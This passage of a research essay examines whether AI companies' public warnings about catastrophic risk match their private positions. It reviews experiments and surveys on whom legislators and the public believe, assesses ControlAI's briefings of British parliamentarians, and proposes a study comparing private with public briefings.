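Both sides could be partly right. A company that gives evaluators access has to control what its staff share, since a careless message could expose security details or trade secrets. But staff who are unsure what they may share will probably share much less than the rules allow, even when they have something important to report. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't judge whether the three researchers broke a sensible rule or OpenAI used a vague one against them.

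Formal protections for whistleblowers are patchy. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies it assessed, had published a whistleblowing policy. The better policies cover misleading statements to regulators, which employees would be best placed to notice. The experts who did the grading gave even these companies low marks for how they investigate complaints, and criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

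### Which gaps are documented and which are alleged

| Gap | Strength of the evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 paper on the EU AI Act and Altman's speeches in 2023 | Documented, but months apart and partly about different risks | Private requests for lighter rules |
| OpenAI's support for testing and Brockman's political group | Documented, though the money isn't OpenAI's | Political spending against rules the company publicly supports |
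| Google DeepMind's warnings and Google's opposition to safety bills | Documented, but different people speak | Lobbying for lighter rules |
| Anthropic's August risk report and its internal data | METR's judgment, with key evidence redacted | Public account less alarming |
| Executives softening their fears for the press | Alleged by one named former employee | Public account less alarming |
| Staff doubts about unreleased models | Reported from anonymous sources | Public account less alarming |
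| Warnings as marketing | Alleged by competitors and critics | Public account more alarming |

The documented differences between what companies say in public and in private are mostly about what they want governments to do. Officials therefore have good reason to be suspicious when a company supports regulation in general, and should ask which bill it would accept and what its trade associations are saying about that bill. There is less evidence that companies also misstate the danger, and most of that evidence suggests they understate it.

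None of the documents or insiders described here reveals an executive who warns of catastrophe in public and dismisses it in private, although sceptics' most common charge is that the warnings are marketing. An executive who did this would be careful not to leave a written record, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that executives are sincere. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may produce better evidence, because the state can demand internal messages written before anyone knew that a court might read them.

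## Surveys and experiments on whom officials and the public believe

Officials who hear an AI company's warning rarely see the internal evidence that would show whether the company means it, so they have to judge by who is speaking, what they say and how they say it. Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which people hear the same warning of catastrophic AI risk from a company head, an employee, an academic or an official. The next best evidence comes from experiments on the wording of messages about AI, older research on speakers with something to gain, and one campaign group's account of briefing British politicians.

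### Emails to state legislators

The closest experiment on policymakers took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office got one of six messages at random. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral facts with a fact sheet, and control messages only described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and geopolitical competition and one about ethics.

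Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link, registered for a webinar on AI, or attended one. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control message and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These increases are relative, so if 5 in 100 control offices had engaged, about 6.4 in 100 would have engaged with expert information and 6.7 in 100 with stories.

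A click is a weak measure of influence because people click on things they doubt as well as things they believe, and an aide may have done the clicking. The legislators might have read the fact sheet and voted as they would have anyway. Every email also came from the same think tank and none was about catastrophe, so the experiment can't show whom legislators believe. Senninger and Seeberg's *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To* also uses clicks on emailed links, but to measure attention, which is a safer interpretation than influence.

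It does suggest that a company that describes a real incident will get at least as much attention as one that offers a technical report. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, add that well-resourced legislatures engaged much more than those that meet for only a month a year. The legislators who most need outside information may therefore be the hardest to reach.

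The political scientist Adam Zelizer used a better measure. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, he describes briefing about 75 legislators in person on real bills while working for a caucus in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each legislator four of them, chosen at random. He could then compare the positions of the roughly 19 legislators briefed on each bill with those of the 56 who weren't. The same approach would work for a briefing on AI risk, though Zelizer's legislators were hearing from a caucus of their own colleagues, whom they had more reason to trust than a company.

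Surveys of legislators about AI are also rare. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* analyses answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states to study how AI policy becomes partisan, not whom legislators trust. These respondents are less than 2% of all state legislators, and those who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

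Kayser-Bril and other sceptics argue that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Participants were American in the first and third experiments, and split evenly between Americans and Britons in the second.

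Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risk, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

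Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The best evidence that they distracted people from present harms came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated their impact 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

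This is good evidence against the simplest version of the sceptics' charge. But respondents could give every danger a high rating, whereas a legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose one subject. Extinction could still displace other subjects in a parliament even if it doesn't do so in people's minds. Hoes and Gilardi also tested headlines, so their results don't show how people would react to the same words from Altman or Amodei.

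Being more worried doesn't necessarily make people want to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst-performing theme, while jobs and children performed best. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, so they had a practical reason to want an accurate answer, but perhaps also a preference for messages they were already using.

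Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) comes closest to testing whether the messenger matters. The firm showed focus groups a script that referred to Musk, Altman and Amodei, and participants dismissed parts of it as implausible fearmongering. After the full extent of the Hugging Face break-in became known, Engagious replaced the references to the three executives with a simple account of the incident. The firm reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect" on the next groups, where most participants had not heard of the break-in.

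Engagious removed the executives' names and added a real event, the break-in, at the same time, so either change could have made the warning more believable. The two rounds also had different participants, who were not randomly assigned. Separating the effects of the two changes would require a third script that described the break-in and kept the executives' names.

### Speakers who argue against their interests

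Psychologists have a fairly detailed account of how people judge a speaker with something to gain. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes an experiment she had run with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. Participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could make major changes, which might ruin the business, or gradual ones, which might leave the river permanently polluted. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

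The speech always took the same side, but the lawyer's background and audience varied. He had worked with either industry or environmental interests, and he spoke either to the company's workers or to environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism. He was more persuasive when his background or audience would have led people to expect him to take the other side.

Participants discounted the predictable speeches for two reasons. When the lawyer had an environmental background, they thought he was sincere but had a distorted view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. When he was speaking to environmentalists, they suspected him of telling the audience what it wanted to hear, a reporting bias.

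Both suspicions apply to AI companies. An official may think that a safety researcher who has worried about extinction for ten years is honest but sees danger everywhere. The same official may think that an executive who describes a dangerous model to a security agency is trying to sell the model. The second suspicion should be weaker when the executive gives the same warning to shareholders, who would rather not hear it.

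Wood's own follow-up was less conclusive. She had 288 female students read an interview in which a young man gave his views on free speech, then another in which he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus. Readers thought him less biased and more influenced by facts when his second position was surprising given his first. The effect on their opinions was only marginally significant, and the thesis is inconsistent about its direction. According to one sentence in the results, the predictable speaker changed more minds, but according to the discussion, the surprising one did. The discussion fits the other ratings better, so the sentence in the results is probably a mistake.

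Readers also remembered fewer arguments from the surprising speaker than from a speaker whose earlier views they didn't know. They may have assumed he was independent and so not examined what he said. Officials run the same risk when a company warns against its own product, because the company could still be wrong about the danger.

This research is hard to apply to AI for the same reason as Calvert's argument about biased advisers, which is that listeners disagree about which way the companies are biased. Participants in the pollution experiment knew what to expect from a lawyer with industry ties, but the same speech by Amodei could make one senator more worried and another more cynical.

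Unlike Wood's students, officials can also ask for a demonstration or question a rival. When Amazon persuaded officials that Fable 5 was unsafe, it had both a written report and a financial interest in the opposite conclusion, so the episode doesn't show which mattered more.

Suspicion of a speaker may also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested whether people at first discount a message because they doubt the speaker's motives, but later remember the message and forget its source. According to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, articles by credible authors changed more minds at first in their experiment, but four weeks later the author's credibility no longer mattered. An official who dismisses a company's claim might repeat it a month later as common knowledge. This could happen as easily with a reassurance as with a warning. A written record of who said what would help, which is one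 advantage of a formal report over a conversation.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't reliably protect listeners from biased advice. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, or they may have expected the guessers to discount what they said. Similarly, if an AI executive opens a briefing by disclosing a large shareholding, officials still have to work out how much to discount the rest of the briefing.

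### How much people trust companies, governments and scientists

Most Americans have little confidence in how companies or the government handle AI. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Pew found more confidence in scientists in October 2024, when 76% of 9,593 adults said they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. But that question was about scientists in general, and many of the best-known AI scientists work for the companies that the public distrusts.

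*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Only 21% said they trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Yet when asked who should regulate AI, respondents preferred the companies that develop it. Perhaps they thought only the companies understood the technology, which is also why governments depend on them.

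All three surveys predate Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, so they can't show whether it made people trust the companies less or believe their warnings more. The resignation could easily have done both, since someone who concludes from it that a company is reckless may also conclude that its product is as dangerous as its staff say.

General attitudes to AI are easier to measure than trust. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* asked US voters which of four descriptions best matched their view of AI, and 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". A voter could choose "a big threat" because of worries about jobs, children or extinction, so the 36% shouldn't be taken as support for any particular warning.

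Public concern also has only a weak influence on officials. Aaronson and Moreno examined how three governments consulted the public on AI. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, and officials showed little sign of acting on them. Aaronson and Moreno think officials tend to rely on people who have developed or invested in AI. If so, a company may influence policy more than voters do, even if most voters distrust it.

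### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, is a useful comparison with AI companies because it sells no AI models. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes leading its work with British politicians between September 2024 and February 2026. She gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

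The team asked each politician to support a public statement that mentions the risk of extinction, says superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, although staffers and MPs who saw an early version had said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez says the first ten were the hardest to win, and that after 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues.

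The number had reached 125 by 5 May, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza's assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. About 48.5% of politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. There was no comparison group, and politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so the meetings may have persuaded fewer of them than this rate suggests.

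Some politicians would probably have signed anyway. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by May. Even if the 48.5% rate applied to all of them, meetings would account for only about 80 of the 125 signatures, so dozens of politicians must have signed without a meeting. García Martínez also credits outside events, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

Everyone reporting these results has an interest in them. ControlAI says in its *2025 Impact report* that it "sparked" two debates in the House of Lords, and it has good reason to describe its work this way because it relies on donations. lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a group founded partly by ControlAI staff, and they recommend giving ControlAI more money. They compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and find it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. Zero Hour,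 a climate campaign, gained about 45 a year, while ControlAI gained over 90. But they chose the comparisons themselves, and the campaigns asked for different things.

They class ControlAI's request as demanding. I think it was easier than that, at least for members of the governing party, because the statement asks the government to deliver "on its promise" of binding regulation. Signing it doesn't commit anyone to the prohibition ControlAI wants. In late July, Fortune (2026) still put the number of supporters at more than 125, so recruitment may have slowed after May.

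Passing laws is a harder test than collecting signatures. Alex Sobel MP, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment in March that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not considered it by the time of lgonza's assessment. Sobel has also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

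ControlAI mostly reached ordinary members of Parliament, while AI companies met ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. British ministers publish a list of such meetings but not what anyone said in them.

ControlAI opens its statement by telling politicians that the heads of leading AI companies, along with scientists and Nobel Prize winners, have called for action on extinction risk. ControlAI has nothing to sell, and it was using the companies' public warnings as evidence. It couldn't have done this if the companies had warned only in private.

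### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

Experiments and real events most consistently show the value of presenting something concrete. State legislators paid at least as much attention to a story as to expert facts, and focus groups took AI risk more seriously when they heard about Hugging Face. The demonstration of jailbroken models to legislators and Amazon's written report on Fable 5 fit the same pattern. None of these cases involved an abstract estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

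The word "extinction" did worst in Trippenbach and colleagues' message tests, yet more than 100 British politicians signed a ControlAI statement that contained it. The politicians had usually spent a whole meeting on the subject and could ask questions, while the people in the tests had only the message. The tests also measured the average reaction, whereas a campaign can succeed by finding the minority who care. ControlAI's signatories were about 9% of all British parliamentarians, including those in the devolved legislatures.

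Nate Soares found members of Congress who praised his book in private but wouldn't endorse it in public, whereas ControlAI got public support from nearly half the politicians it met. Soares asked politicians to endorse a book that predicts everyone's death, while ControlAI asked them to support a milder statement that colleagues had already signed. Politicians may believe much the same thing in both cases and differ only in what they feel safe saying publicly.

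Surveys are the weakest evidence of what officials will do. Most people distrust AI companies in general, but an official usually has to judge a specific claim from one company, often with a document to read.

### How to test private against public delivery

Researchers could compare private and public warnings directly, without deceiving anyone, by changing only the date of a briefing:

1. A developer picks a test result that would not help an attacker, and outside testers confirm it.
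2. Researchers divide willing legislators into two groups at random. Both get the same 20-minute briefing from the same person.
3. The first group gets it 30 days before the company publishes the result, and learns that it is still private. The second gets it on the day of publication, and learns that it is public.
4. Before and after the briefing, legislators estimate the chance that the model can do what the company describes. They also say whether they would support a particular measure, such as compulsory testing.
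5. Researchers ask again four weeks later, when the first group's briefing is still private, and count the hearings and bills that each group has requested by then.

The researchers should repeat this with several results, some alarming and some reassuring, so that the outcome doesn't depend on one month's news. Because outside testers know the right answer, the study would show whether legislators became more accurate as well as whether they became more worried. They could also vary whether the speaker is an executive, a former employee, an academic or a government tester. Pereira, Perez and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on source credibility with local politicians in six Western countries, using invitations to a webinar on climate policy, so politicians will take part in this kind of research.

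Recruiting enough legislators would be hard. If 30% of one group and 40% of the other supported compulsory testing, researchers would need about 350 legislators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing four speakers with one another would take about 1,400, nearly a fifth of all US state legislators. Researchers could also recruit legislative staff, who often do the reading. Legislators in the first group might talk to colleagues in the second, so it would be safer to assign everyone in a legislature to the same date, but that would require even more participants.

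This design keeps the company's words the same, but a real company can change them to suit the audience. To measure that too, researchers could ask the developer to write one briefing for a closed meeting and another for the public, without first telling it which one they would use. They could then compare how likely and severe the danger sounded in each version, and what the developer asked the government to do.
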